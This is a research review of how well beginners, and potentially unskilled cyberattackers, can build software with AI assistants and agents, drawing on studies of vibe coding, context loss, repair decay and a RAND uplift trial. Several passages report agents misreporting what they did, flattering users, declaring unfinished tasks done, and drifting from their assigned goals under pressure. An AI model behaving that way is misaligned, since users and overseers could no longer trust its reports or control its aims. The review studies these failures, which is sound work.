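This small difference seems to combine two larger effects. The agent group started with better programs, which Balepur and colleagues estimate added about 18 points to their scores. They also understood those programs less well, which took away about 20. After adjusting for the quality of the first version, the estimate slightly favored the other group. The estimates of the two effects are less certain than the basic comparison, because the researchers randomly assigned the AI systems but not how well participants understood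 their programs.

The results for students with different levels of knowledge may be more relevant to unskilled attackers. Among chatbot users, those who scored higher on a web programming quiz built better first versions. Nearly all agent users did well, so the quiz score made no clear difference among them. In both groups, students with higher quiz scores understood their code better.

The students recognised that they understood less but still preferred the agent. One said, "I didn't have to think at all." Those who accepted the agent's changes without reviewing them got 62% of the comprehension questions right, compared with 78% for those who approved the changes file by file. The second group also knew more to begin with, and each group had only six or seven people, so this is weak evidence that careful review improves understanding.

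Balepur and colleagues used an agent built on GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model that is no longer close to the best available. A newer one might have produced an even better first version. The more important limitation here is that they took the agent away before the second task. Attackers can usually keep theirs, and may need to understand the code only when the agent cannot fix its own mistakes.

### What the results imply for the chance of repair

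The repair rate, r, is the chance that someone notices something is wrong, finds the cause and fixes it. The university students who knew that their program was faulty found 70% of the bugs and fixed 97% of those, which makes r about 0.68. With an AI that gets each step right 90% of the time, someone with that repair rate would finish a ten-step chain 72% of the time. That is much closer to the 82% calculated for an expert than to the 39% for a beginner with an r of 0.1.

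The estimate falls if beginners aren't told that there is a bug. The first-year students who only read the code found 34.5% of the bugs. If they had fixed 97% of those, r would be about 0.33, and the chance of finishing the same chain would be about 50%. This calculation combines results from different students and tasks, so it is only a rough guide. But it suggests that silent failures can hold a beginner back more than difficulty fixing bugs.

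Both figures are probably too high for an unskilled attacker working without AI help. All of these students had taken programming courses, and their programs were short and had a stated purpose. An untrained attacker may have none of these advantages. An r of 0.1 is plausible for such a person, but none of these researchers measured it.

The formula also leaves out the damage beginners do, because it assumes that a failed repair leaves everything as it was. Suppose a beginner has a 2% chance of breaking each working step. If the AI gets 99% of steps right and r is 0.1, the chance of finishing a ten-step chain falls from 91% to 75%. With an AI that reliable, a beginner's unnecessary changes can do more harm than their repairs do good.

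How r changes when an AI helps the beginner with the repair is largely unmeasured here. The AI can find bugs that the person would miss, as GPT-4 did, and can write the fix. The person's own knowledge then matters only for the failures that the AI also gets wrong. A beginner's r for those failures could be close to zero even if their r for ordinary bugs, with AI help, was close to one.

These studies also don't show how often people give up outside a classroom. In the school study, 72 pupils attempted the first program and 51 attempted the fifth, but a lesson has a fixed length, so some may have run out of time. Attackers who are still trying after several failures are likely to be movers, because the stoppers will already have given up.

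## What happens when beginners build software through AI

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" in a February 2025 post, which *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding* (Geng, Mulla et al., 2025) quotes in full. He accepted every change the AI proposed without reading it. When he got error messages, he pasted them in without comment, which usually fixed the problem. When it didn't, he worked around the bug or asked for random changes until it went away. He considered this good enough for "throwaway weekend projects". Geng and colleagues point out that Karpathy is an expert who can repair the code himself when this method fails, which a beginner can't do.

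*Vibe Coding in Software Development*, which draws on 239 sources for its definitions, reports that some developers use "vibe coding" to mean handing the whole job to an agent, while others use it for work in which they still read and edit the code. Only the people who neither read nor edit the code are in a position like an unskilled attacker's.

In vibe coding, the user's only part in debugging is to notice a problem and give the AI evidence about it. An error message is good evidence because it often shows the line where the program stopped. But a program that runs and does the wrong thing may produce no message, so the user has to describe the problem. If a shared shopping list sometimes loses an item, "the list is broken" gives the AI almost no information, while "milk disappeared when my sister and I both had the list open" nearly identifies the cause. Writing the better description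 takes no knowledge of code, but it does take the habit of noticing when something fails and when it doesn't.

### Nineteen students on Replit

Geng and colleagues watched 19 students each spend an hour building a web application for managing a personal budget. Nine were taking an introductory Java course, and ten, mostly in their final year, were taking an advanced software engineering course. They worked in Replit, a browser-based service in which an agent builds an application from a description and the user sees a working preview instead of the code.

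The researchers labelled 1,830 actions. Students were trying out the preview in 64% of them, writing a prompt in 21%, and reading or editing code and logs in 7%. These figures count actions, not minutes, so they understate the time spent reading if a student studied one file for a long time. But students edited code or logs by hand only 13 times in the study. Attempts to fix something made up 61% of their prompts.

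The introductory students gave the AI less information than the advanced students did. On average, 29% of their prompts were complaints such as "it's still not working", with little or no new detail, compared with 8% for the advanced students. Seven of the ten advanced students wrote prompts about particular pieces of code, including one who asked whether line 118 of a certain file was passing on the right data. Only one of the nine introductory students wrote prompts like these. Nine advanced students looked at the code at some point, compared with four introductory students. Reading it might not have helped the introductory students much, since Zi and colleagues found that students who had taken one course could rarely predict what AI-written code would do.

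Both groups tested mostly with typical input, which made up 92% of their actions in the preview. Unusual input, such as a negative number or an empty field, made up 2%. Nobody wrote an automated test. Geng and colleagues think many students were still struggling with basic bugs and never reached the stage where unusual cases would matter.

It is unclear how much the vague prompts hurt the results, because the researchers labelled actions instead of scoring the finished applications. An agent that can read all the files may find a fault even when the complaint is vague. But the introductory students had some training, so complete beginners might write vaguer prompts.

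Four students, two from each course, threw their projects away and started again. One wanted to use a more familiar web framework. The other three had bugs that further prompting did not fix, and they restarted with simpler requests. Starting again lets a beginner recover without understanding the code, but it discards whatever already worked.

### Rolling the dice

Chou, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Building Software by Rolling the Dice*, studied about 16 hours of livestreams by seven vibe coders, who wrote 254 prompts in that time. They counted a prompt as "rolling the dice" if it repeated an earlier request without adding information, for example by rewording it or pasting the same error message again. Two of the streamers did this in nearly 40% of their prompts, while the others typically did it in under 20%.

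One of the two, whom the researchers call V5, was not a professional programmer and never opened a file in nearly five hours of recordings. At one point V5 sent 31 prompts in a row, over an hour, that contained only error messages. V5 did not understand a term in the messages and envied senior developers, who would have recognised it. V5 also asked the AI whether an error was important enough to fix. When two parts of the program were changing the same data at once, V5 suggested adding delays, which can make the bug rarer but do not remove it. The usual solution is to make one part wait until the other has finished.

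If each paste had an independent 10% chance of solving the problem, 31 pastes would have had a 96% chance of solving it. Such a long run suggests that the chance was much lower or that the attempts tended to fail together, as repeated runs of an AI on the same task often do. V5 complained of getting the same errors again, which makes it less likely that each fix worked and uncovered another error.

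The other heavy repeater was a professional programmer working outside their field on a 3D game, who admitted to not knowing enough about game engines to instruct the AI properly. This suggests that users need to know the subject as well as how to program, though it is only one person. They also forgot their own instructions, asking for a grid 30 tiles wide and later demanding to know why a grid of 20 was missing. So when an AI loses context, the user may not be able to supply it again.

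More skilled streamers could break out of an error loop. After the AI failed to fix a bug, one streamer read the code and fixed it by hand. Another often repeated requests, adding a theory or technical detail each time. Several people used methods that a beginner could copy, such as restoring the last working version, asking for smaller changes or switching to another model. These methods still require the user to know which version worked, which is hard when a new feature silently breaks an old one.

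Livestreams are an unusual sample. Sarkar and Drosos (2025), who studied similar videos in *Vibe coding*, warn that most vibe coding probably isn't performed for an audience. One streamer told viewers they would accept every change "without even reading". Viewers can also help, as when one of V5's viewers suggested a way to make the AI reason for longer. Streamers may therefore be more reckless than people working alone, but also better advised.

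### How often people give up

*Vibe Coding in Practice* analyzed what people wrote about vibe coding in 101 blog posts, articles and similar sources. Of 132 passages that described the experience, 85 (64%) were about instant success and 14 (11%) were about a breakdown or an abandoned project. One article could supply several passages, so these percentages are not shares of people or projects. People who gave up quickly also have little reason to write about it. The figures therefore show that both outcomes occur, but not how often.

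The same researchers later surveyed 162 vibe coders on these themes in *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026). The sample had equal numbers of non-developers, novices and professionals. The table gives each group's median answer on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals | Detectable difference? |
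|---|---|---|---|---|
| I sometimes abandon a task when the output gets too messy or buggy | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | No |
| I prompt again instead of debugging by hand | 4 | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| I sometimes give up debugging because I can't understand the AI's code | 4 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| I can build software I could not have built otherwise | 5 | 4 | 3 | Yes |

The survey did not detect a difference in task abandonment between experience levels. It was large enough that it would probably have detected a medium-sized difference, but it could have missed a small one. The similar answers may partly reflect harder tasks among professionals, 69% of whom used vibe coding for work, compared with 28% of non-developers. Abandoning a task can also mean different things, since a professional who gives up on the AI's version can write their own.

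Non-developers were more likely than the other two groups to give up on debugging because they couldn't understand the code. This is the survey's best evidence that lack of skill still limits people who have AI. A further analysis found that people who did more programming without AI re-prompted the AI less and checked its code more, but found no clear predictor of giving up.

People can report only the failures they noticed and remember, which rules out most silent ones. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users to recall a time when an agent had let them down. Only half described a specific failure, and the answers covered 14 of the 23 kinds on the researchers' list. After participants read example scenarios, at least one person reported experiencing each of the 23. How often people recalled a kind of failure had no detectable relationship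 with how many had experienced it. For example, 13 of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. Self-reports can therefore show that a problem exists and how people say they respond, but they don't reliably show how common it is.

### When an agent gets stuck

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026, *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*) watched 31 people use two commercial agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator, to plan a holiday, make a slide deck or decide how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. The participants were new to agents, though most used chatbots often. The researchers chose tasks they knew the agents could do, and participants generally completed them.

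Even so, 14 of the 31 ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. Operator generally froze without an error message, so these users, unlike V5, had nothing to paste. Many didn't realise anything had failed, and others blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves. One saw the agent "circling" as it tried to use something it could not access.

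The interviewer sometimes asked participants what they thought was happening, which may have alerted them to failures they would have missed alone. The study also had no comparison group working without an agent, so it identifies obstacles but doesn't measure how much the agent helped.

Mittal and colleagues studied what goes wrong in longer tasks by compiling a list of failures from 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, written between January 2025 and June 2026. The most common complaint, at 15% of the failures they identified, was that an agent kept running without making progress. Another 10% were about agents misreporting what they had done. The researchers left out cases where an agent wasn't capable of the task, so their list covers only part of what can stop a beginner.

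Over those 18 months, the share of complaints about agents departing from instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21%, while the share about agents running on, wasting resources or stopping too early rose. Mittal and colleagues suggest that users gave agents larger tasks as the agents became better at following instructions. If so, this supports the argument that people with better AI become more ambitious and get stuck on different problems. But shares of complaints don't show whether failures became more or less common overall.

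The 73 experienced users also described what they did, or would do, after each failure. One compared the agent's changes with the original files, discarded all of them and made the fix by hand. Another stopped the agent, did not use its work and later limited how long it could run. Among people who had experienced a failure, the most common longer-term change was giving the agent different instructions (36% of their answers). Some restricted what the agent could do without permission, and others began checking its work themselves.

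A beginner can stop an agent, discard its work and write new instructions, but checking the changes and fixing problems by hand are much harder without technical knowledge. Users tended to check the work by hand when an agent had misreported it, so silent failures are the kind beginners are least equipped to deal with. Participants, 45% of whom were software engineers, also expected the most serious kinds of failure to be the hardest to notice.

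### From students to attackers

None of these studies observed attackers, so applying their findings to attackers requires inference. Attackers usually have more time than the students on Replit, but V5's hour of pasting suggests that persistence alone may achieve little. Time also affects uplift less than success, because someone with weeks to spare could use them to learn without AI.

Attackers may also need less from their software. A budget application has to keep working as its owner adds features, but a program for a single theft can be badly written and impossible to maintain. Karpathy's restriction to throwaway projects would hardly limit such an attacker. This raises the expected uplift, because some of the worst faults of AI-written code would matter little. The effect is smaller for a criminal who needs software that runs for months.

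Many attackers can also switch to easier targets, whereas the students had a fixed assignment. This makes unreliable AI more useful to an attacker than to a student, although attackers with purchased kits can switch targets too.

Other differences make an attack harder than a student project. The students knew what a budget application should do and could see in the preview whether theirs worked. An attacker has no teacher's tests and usually little information about the target. If nothing happens, the cause might be a bug, a wrong assumption about the target or a defender who has blocked the attempt. Operator's users also had to guess the cause when it froze, and many guessed wrong.

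*Who's the Leader?* (Bo, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) studied a task with this kind of unclear feedback. Eight people with limited machine learning experience used ChatGPT to debug a program that trained a model to predict whether someone had a high income. The program contained three planted problems and gave no obvious sign of when all of them were fixed. The original program scored 0.16 on a standard measure of predictions about new cases, and the participants' versions scored between 0 and 0.28, so at least one person made it worse. Participants who followed ChatGPT's suggestions generally did worse than those who directed it with their own ideas. Scores also closely tracked results on a knowledge quiz, although eight people are too few to establish how strong the relationship is. The study used a small 2024 model, and a current one would probably find all three problems.

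Many of the ways beginners fix mistakes also depend on being able to undo them. A student can restore yesterday's version or delete the project. An attacker can do the same with their own program but not with somebody else's computer, where a failed attempt may crash the system or alert its owner.

Skilled people also have trouble with unfamiliar systems, but they have ways to cope. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, observed 13 experienced developers using agents. Three who were working outside their specialism let the agent write the code and did not necessarily review it. They still watched its decisions closely, and between them they refused to let it install some packages and used a debugger when its code did not work properly. An unskilled attacker lacks both this general engineering judgement and knowledge of the target.

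The effect of these differences depends on the attack. If success is obvious and a failed attempt has little consequence for the attacker, attackers should get more out of unreliable AI than the students did, because they can keep trying and move on to other victims. The student studies probably make an attack look easier than it is when success is hard to recognise or a failure warns the defender.

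The largest uncertainty about uplift is what the attacker would have done without AI. In the survey by Fawzy and colleagues, the median non-developer strongly agreed that vibe coding let them build software they could not otherwise have built. This suggests a large uplift in making software, but the uplift would be smaller for an attacker who could have bought a kit instead.

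## How often AI systems lose context, repeat errors or drift

The students on Replit may have got stuck because their complaints were vague, because the AI's fixes were bad, or both. To study the AI's part separately, researchers script the user's messages or let an agent work alone, then measure what goes wrong. Their results suggest that in newer systems, goal drift has shrunk the most and context loss has shrunk less. Agents now repair more of their own mistakes, but they still tend to repeat fixes that have failed. There is no good evidence that silent failures have become rarer.

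### Context loss

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested what happens when a user gives an AI the same instructions in pieces instead of all at once. In one problem, a boy called Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while two melt every 15 minutes, and the AI has to work out how long he needs to collect 60. In one version, the AI receives the whole problem in one message. In the other, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and later messages add the rate, the target and the melting one at a time. A second AI plays the user and chooses which piece to reveal next.

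Researchers prepared 600 instructions covering six kinds of task: Python functions, database queries, commands to other software, arithmetic, table captions and summaries of long documents. They simulated more than 200,000 conversations, using 15 models and running each combination ten times. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions were split across several messages. GPT-4.1 got 93% of database queries right from complete instructions and 46% from split ones. Listing the same pieces as bullet points in one message lowered performance by only about 5%, so rewording the instructions was not the main cause of the drop.

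The ten runs separate two reasons for a lower average score, reduced aptitude and increased unreliability. Aptitude is a model's best-case ability, measured by the score it reaches in its top tenth of runs. Unreliability is the gap between that score and the one that marks its bottom tenth. A model that scores 90 on a good run and 80 on a bad one has an aptitude of 90 and an unreliability of 10. If its bad runs fall to 30, its unreliability rises to 60 and its average drops, although its aptitude is still 90. Giving the instructions in pieces lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%, leaving good and bad runs of the same task about 50 points apart. The models could usually still do the task, but they were much less likely to succeed on a single try.

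The models tended to answer before they had all the information, filling the gaps with assumptions. They then built on those answers even when a later message contradicted them. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to the ones in between. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 91% when one message contained all the information and 59% when the information was split across messages. Repeating all of it in a final message raised the score only to 77%. That message contained everything the model needed, so the remaining 14-point loss came from the earlier conversation.

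Beginners often ask for software piecemeal. A programmer who wants a booking calendar may mention cancellations, time zones and double bookings at the start, knowing that they affect the design, while a beginner is more likely to mention each one after seeing it go wrong. Laban and Hayashi also expect novices to be affected most, because they are less able to give complete instructions at the start. Their simulated user stayed on the subject and eventually supplied every detail, which real users often don't do. It revealed one detail per message, which is extreme, but in a smaller experiment the models became much less reliable even when the instructions were split into just two messages.

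Laban's team repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward in February 2026. The average loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. In September, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same instructions in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* to compare newer models with GPT-4o. Piecemeal instructions lowered scores on a 100-point scale by 14 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16 for Grok 4.5 and 19 for GPT-4o. These losses are in points, not percentages of the starting score, so they aren't comparable with the 33%, but they do suggest slow progress. Grok had the highest score on complete instructions but not the smallest loss, so a model's score on ordinary tests is a poor guide to how well it handles piecemeal instructions.

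Li and colleagues also tested whether the models' own earlier answers caused the failures. They replayed each conversation with all but the model's last answer replaced by the word "Acknowledged". On tasks with a right or wrong result, this turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes, but 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures. Replacing the earlier answers helped most when the model was writing commands for other software. It made results worse in programming, perhaps because the earlier answers contained useful code.

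Replacing a single answer improved the result in 64% of 237 conversations that had gone badly. Each conversation got about six such attempts, so luck accounts for some of the improvement, but in a check on one model, replacing an answer helped more than rerunning the conversation. No simple rule, such as removing the latest answer, identified the harmful one. Someone who understands the task might spot it, but a beginner would probably have to discard the whole conversation.

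Some of this loss comes from how developers train models, and better training can reduce it. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a method that teaches a model to wait to answer until it has enough information. The method raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small, older model, from 45% to 72% on instructions given in pieces.

Programming projects also lose features that used to work. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-4o, over eight rounds of requests. Depending on the model, between 40% and 73% of tasks lost some behaviour that had been correct, and later rounds rarely restored it. Newer systems have the same problem. Among the four applications that Vir and colleagues had coding systems build in August 2026, a task board lost a rule, as the workshop timetable did. The board was supposed to stop users from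 moving a task straight from "not started" to "finished", but all three coding systems, one of them running Claude Opus 4.7, dropped that rule when a later request turned the board into a whiteboard. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) tested 15 models on repeatedly extending their own programs, and none passed every checkpoint on any problem.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues found that language models did worse at keeping a running total after seeing errors in their earlier answers. They suggest this happens because developers first train models to continue text plausibly, and a plausible continuation of a conversation full of mistakes may be another mistake. When their earlier answers contained no errors, the largest models were almost perfect even on the hundredth turn, but their accuracy fell as the researchers planted more errors. Telling models to check their own work did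 not fully solve the problem. Removing the earlier turns reduced it, as did letting the models reason before answering.

Later results make it less certain that reasoning fixes this problem. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put wrong answers into conversations with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models' performance fell by 38% on geometry problems and 40% on programming problems, even though Gemini could reason for a limited time before it answered. In tests that also included smaller models, raising the number of repeated mistakes from one to five lowered performance by at least another 14%. A wrong suggestion from the user did similar harm. Each model was given only programming problems it had already failed once, so the effect on easy requests may be smaller. But the set-up resembles a beginner's conversation in an important way, because nobody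 tells the AI that its earlier answer was wrong.

A user who pastes in an error message does tell the AI that something is wrong, but this also becomes less useful with repetition. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, gave 18 models short Python problems and five chances to repair a program that failed its tests. They described the effectiveness of repair attempt t with the curve

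E(t) = E₀e^(−λt)

where E₀ is the model's success rate before any repairs and λ is how quickly its repairs lose effectiveness. Effectiveness halves every (ln 2)/λ attempts. For Qwen2.5-Coder, λ was 0.46, which means a half-life of one and a half attempts and a quarter of the original effectiveness after three. GPT-3.5 Turbo, with a λ of 1.33, had only 2% left by then. Most of the models lost between 60% and 80% within two or three attempts.

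The curve can fall even if the model isn't getting worse, because the first attempts solve the easy problems and leave the hard ones. Adnan and Kuhn found better evidence of decline by clearing the conversation partway through and giving the model the original problem again. With the same total of six attempts, Llama 3.1 8B solved 82% of the problems instead of 73%, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 92% instead of 84%. They tried restarting at two different points, and each of the nine models they report did better with at least one of them, though often by only a percentage point or two. Choosing the better of two results also slightly overstates the benefit.

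Most of those models are small or old, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved every problem within about two attempts. Newer models show the same pattern on problems that are hard enough. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) gave models including GPT-5.3 Codex, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 five passes to repair their code. Most of the successful repairs came in the first two passes. After that, the models kept returning to the same places and making similar changes. More reasoning did not help most of the models. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026) found diminishing returns in four existing repair tools and in a simulation of a person asking a chatbot for fixes. V5, the streamer who pasted 31 error messages in a row, would probably have done better to start a new conversation after the third.

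Showing a model its own failed program can hurt its next attempt, depending on the model. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that models with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards, were less likely to succeed after seeing their failed program than after getting the same request again without it. The difference disappeared at 7 billion parameters.

Asking an AI to check its work without telling it what is wrong has mixed results. In *SciΠvot* (2026), five recent models made judgements about research projects and then reviewed their answers twice. The first review corrected 422 errors and introduced 302, but the second introduced more errors (305) than it corrected (264). The schoolchildren who fixed one bug and added another had the same problem, although they could check their programs by running them. A beginner who keeps asking "are you sure?" gives the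 AI no new evidence and may lead it to change a correct answer.

### How often agents repair their own mistakes

An agent can usually see the results of its actions, so it is more likely to recover from an error than a model rereading its own answer. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 records of agents using websites, documents and spreadsheets. Two AI models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every label. The agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors without help, typically within two or three steps, although one recovery took 78 steps.

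The recovery rate has improved between model generations. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 46% of its errors, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released later in 2025, repaired 66%. Easier tasks do not explain the gap, which was almost the same on tasks where both models had made errors. For an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time, the recovery formula gives a 57% chance of finishing a ten-step chain without the user's help at the older model's repair rate, and a 71% chance at the newer one's.

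These rates don't apply directly to other work. GPT-5, running in different software on web tasks, repaired only a third of its errors. The formula is also too strict in some cases and too generous in others. Agents that repaired none of their errors still completed 21% of their tasks, and even when agents repaired every error the researchers had found, they completed only 60%.

Agents that had recovered from one mistake recovered from a later mistake of the same type 76% of the time, compared with 48% for a different type. They may have learned from the first recovery, or some types of mistake may be easier to repair. Agents do not reliably carry what they learn into a new attempt. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) retested agents on tasks they had failed and then solved. An ordinary agent's fixes still worked 52% of the time at the second encounter and 43% at the third. A method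 that made the agent record its lessons raised these figures to 77% and 67%. An attacker who repeats one attack against many victims may therefore find the agent stuck again on a problem it has already solved. The attacker could avoid much of this difficulty by saving the working program and reusing it, which takes little skill.

Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, compared successful and failed runs in 9,374 attempts by 19 coding agents to fix 500 real bugs in open-source Python projects. Any one agent's failed runs tended to be longer than its successful ones, because hard bugs both take longer and cause more failures. But among different agents' runs on the same bug, the successful ones tended to be longer. A beginner therefore can't tell from how long an agent has been running whether it is stuck.

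How an agent uses its actions is more informative than how many it takes. Successful agents read more of the relevant code before changing anything and put more effort into testing. On one bug that needed a one-line fix, GPT-4 took 36 actions and Claude Sonnet 4 took 37, both running in the same agent software. Claude reproduced the bug, made one edit and tested it several times. GPT-4 found the right file but edited it repeatedly, introduced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests.

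Most of these differences came from the model, not from the software around it. Agents were far more likely to succeed and fail on the same bugs if they shared a model than if they shared software, and differences between software packages shrank as models improved. This helps beginners, who can choose a strong model more easily than they can build a good set-up for a weak one. However, all 19 agents failed on the same 12 bugs, even though each needed changes to no more than ten lines. The best agent found the right file every time, but didn't account for how that part of the program affected the rest. Unlike a beginner, an expert could explain this to the agent.

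### Goal drift

Researchers measuring goal drift need a task in which every action shows which goal the agent is pursuing. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had agents manage the investments of a fictional firm. The instructions set one goal, such as maximising profit. The agents then received news stories and emails from colleagues promoting a conflicting goal, such as cutting carbon emissions, but none ordered them to switch goals. The simulation ran for 30 steps, each representing three months of trading.

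Their drift score measures how much less of its budget an agent spends on shares that fit its goal when it is under this pressure. If that spending falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. Scores range from 0, for no drift, to 1. Four models from 2024 all drifted. They scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. Adding a firm instruction to pursue only the assigned goal reduced the drift in every case. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four, kept almost perfectly to its goal in the hardest setting for more than 100,000 tokens, about as much text as a novel. The evidence suggests that agents increasingly copy patterns in their own record as it gets longer, which is similar to the explanation for why earlier errors lead to more errors.

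In March 2026, Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Inherited Goal Drift*. They scored the agent's position at each step from 0 (all its money in shares that fit the goal) to 1 (none of it), with 0.5 for an even split, so an agent could return to 0 after a lapse. They also used a firm and explicit instruction, which makes drift less likely. Over 30 steps, only GPT-4o mini, which belonged to the original group, drifted noticeably. The newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, stayed almost exactly at 0.

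The newer models did much worse when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. Menon and colleagues gave them the record of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted from its goal, and let them continue for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini that does not reason before answering generally drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but struggled to carry it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal.

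In a related test, the agent had to favour low emissions for a while and then switch to profit. Several models given a muddled record invested new money in the right shares but failed to sell the old ones. A user who read only the agent's stated goal would have thought nothing was wrong.

A model's own record can also mislead it. When the researchers changed the goal after 15 steps, Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old one, while the reasoning version of Claude usually switched. These results depend on the setting. Inherited records had different effects in a second simulation, where agents ordered the queue in a hospital emergency room. The main takeover test also relied on a single drifted run, which all the models inherited.

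A beginner's session could plausibly do similar harm. After a few hours, it may contain wrong guesses, half-finished plans and abandoned requests, and an agent might follow those instead of the latest instruction. Nobody has tested this. The record in the experiment pulled steadily in one direction, while a beginner's would contain contradictory requests. These might confuse an agent more, or they might cancel out and have less effect.

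### Silent failures

Starting a new session removes the record of a mistake, but it doesn't undo a mistaken change the agent has already made to a file or somebody's computer. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that filled in grids, such as a weekly plan, by looking up the right meal or venue for each slot. Of the 1,074 tasks the agents declared finished, 393 (37%) still contained a wrong entry that the system had confirmed as saved.

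They then gave 319 unfinished plans that contained such an error to both GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model's score was the share of the next few entries it got right, and those entries usually included the faulty one.

| What the new agent saw | Entries correct |
|---|---|
| The original record | 50% |
| The original record and a note with no useful information | 51% |
| The original record and a truthful note about the mistake | 66% |
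| A record altered to show the correct entry, with the plan still wrong | 44% |

Although the altered record contained the right answer, the agents did worse with it than with the unaltered record, perhaps because it showed the work as already done. In a second test, which used simulated everyday applications, the agents took over after a change had failed to take effect. They completed 28% of tasks when the record wrongly showed that the change had succeeded and 45% when it correctly showed that the change had failed.

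When a conversation has gone wrong, Laban's team recommends asking the AI to summarise all the requests and starting a new chat from the summary. That should work well if the conversation has only produced text. If earlier steps have changed something, the new session also needs to know which of them failed. A beginner who wrongly believes that a step worked will pass that mistake on to the new session. The problem is worse for an attacker, who may be unable to inspect the target to find out what the earlier steps did.

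Vir and colleagues found 23 failures, many of which a careful user could notice without reading code. All three systems built image galleries in which clicking on one picture opened another. Other failures appeared only later. For example, the galleries stored a user's favourites by their position on the page, so reloading could attach them to different pictures. An attacker's program rarely has an interface that makes such faults visible.

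## Controlled trials of beginners using chat assistants

Researchers can use scripted conversations to measure an AI's mistakes, but not how often those mistakes stop a real beginner. To find that out, they compare beginners who have AI with similar beginners who don't. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign the AI at random, so the two groups should be about equally able at the start. A large difference at the end then probably comes from the AI. Such experiments are often called "human uplift studies". *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls this name a misnomer, because some of the studies find that AI doesn't improve people's performance. The paper reports interviews with 16 practitioners about the difficulties of running these studies.

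### The RAND trial

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to test how much AI helps less skilled attackers, and Aguirre and colleagues ran the trial between September 2025 and January 2026. Their 157 participants included novices and people with technical skills, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Half could use leading AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other half were in control groups without AI. According to Sperisen and colleagues, the models worked as chatbots, and participants had eight hours for the challenges.

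The challenges made up three attack chains, each a series of questions that led to a complete attack. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Hardly anyone completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Across the chains and skill levels, the differences in completion were generally not statistically significant, so chance alone could plausibly explain them.

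Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. These differences were not significant either. They might also understate the benefit, because they compare only people who finished. If AI enables some novices to finish who would otherwise have failed, those novices are probably slow and lower the AI group's average speed.

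Both sets of figures suggest that AI helps novices more than it helps people with technical skills. Other studies have found similar "skill-levelling", which is unsurprising because basic explanations are most useful to people who don't already know them. Aguirre and colleagues still describe their own evidence for it as limited.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain, which Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue, rather than helping equally with every step. This kind of help does little for a whole attack if the later steps stay hard. That may be why the researchers recommend that future tests focus on bottlenecks, where a little help could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

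The benefit at later steps is also harder to measure, because only people who pass the early steps reach them. In the control group these are the most able novices, while in the AI group they include weaker novices who got that far with the AI's help. Comparing only the people who reach a late step can therefore make AI look less useful there than it is.

### What an insignificant result can show

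A statistically insignificant result may be compatible with both no effect and a large one, so it doesn't show that AI made no difference. A trial's statistical power, the probability that it will detect a real effect of a given size, depends mainly on the number of participants and how often they succeed.

A trial of this size can have little power to detect a real effect. Suppose, using invented but realistic numbers, that 40 novices have AI, 40 do not, and AI raises the completion rate from 20% to 38%. The measured gain would typically miss the true 18-point gain by about ten points in either direction, and the trial would get a significant result only about 44% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain, it would need about 95 novices in each group.

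Comparing the gains of two skill levels takes even more people, because both gains are uncertain. With 40 people in each of the four groups, chance would typically shift the difference between the two gains by about 15 points. The difference in the RAND trial was 13 points (18 minus 5), so it is weak evidence that novices gain more.

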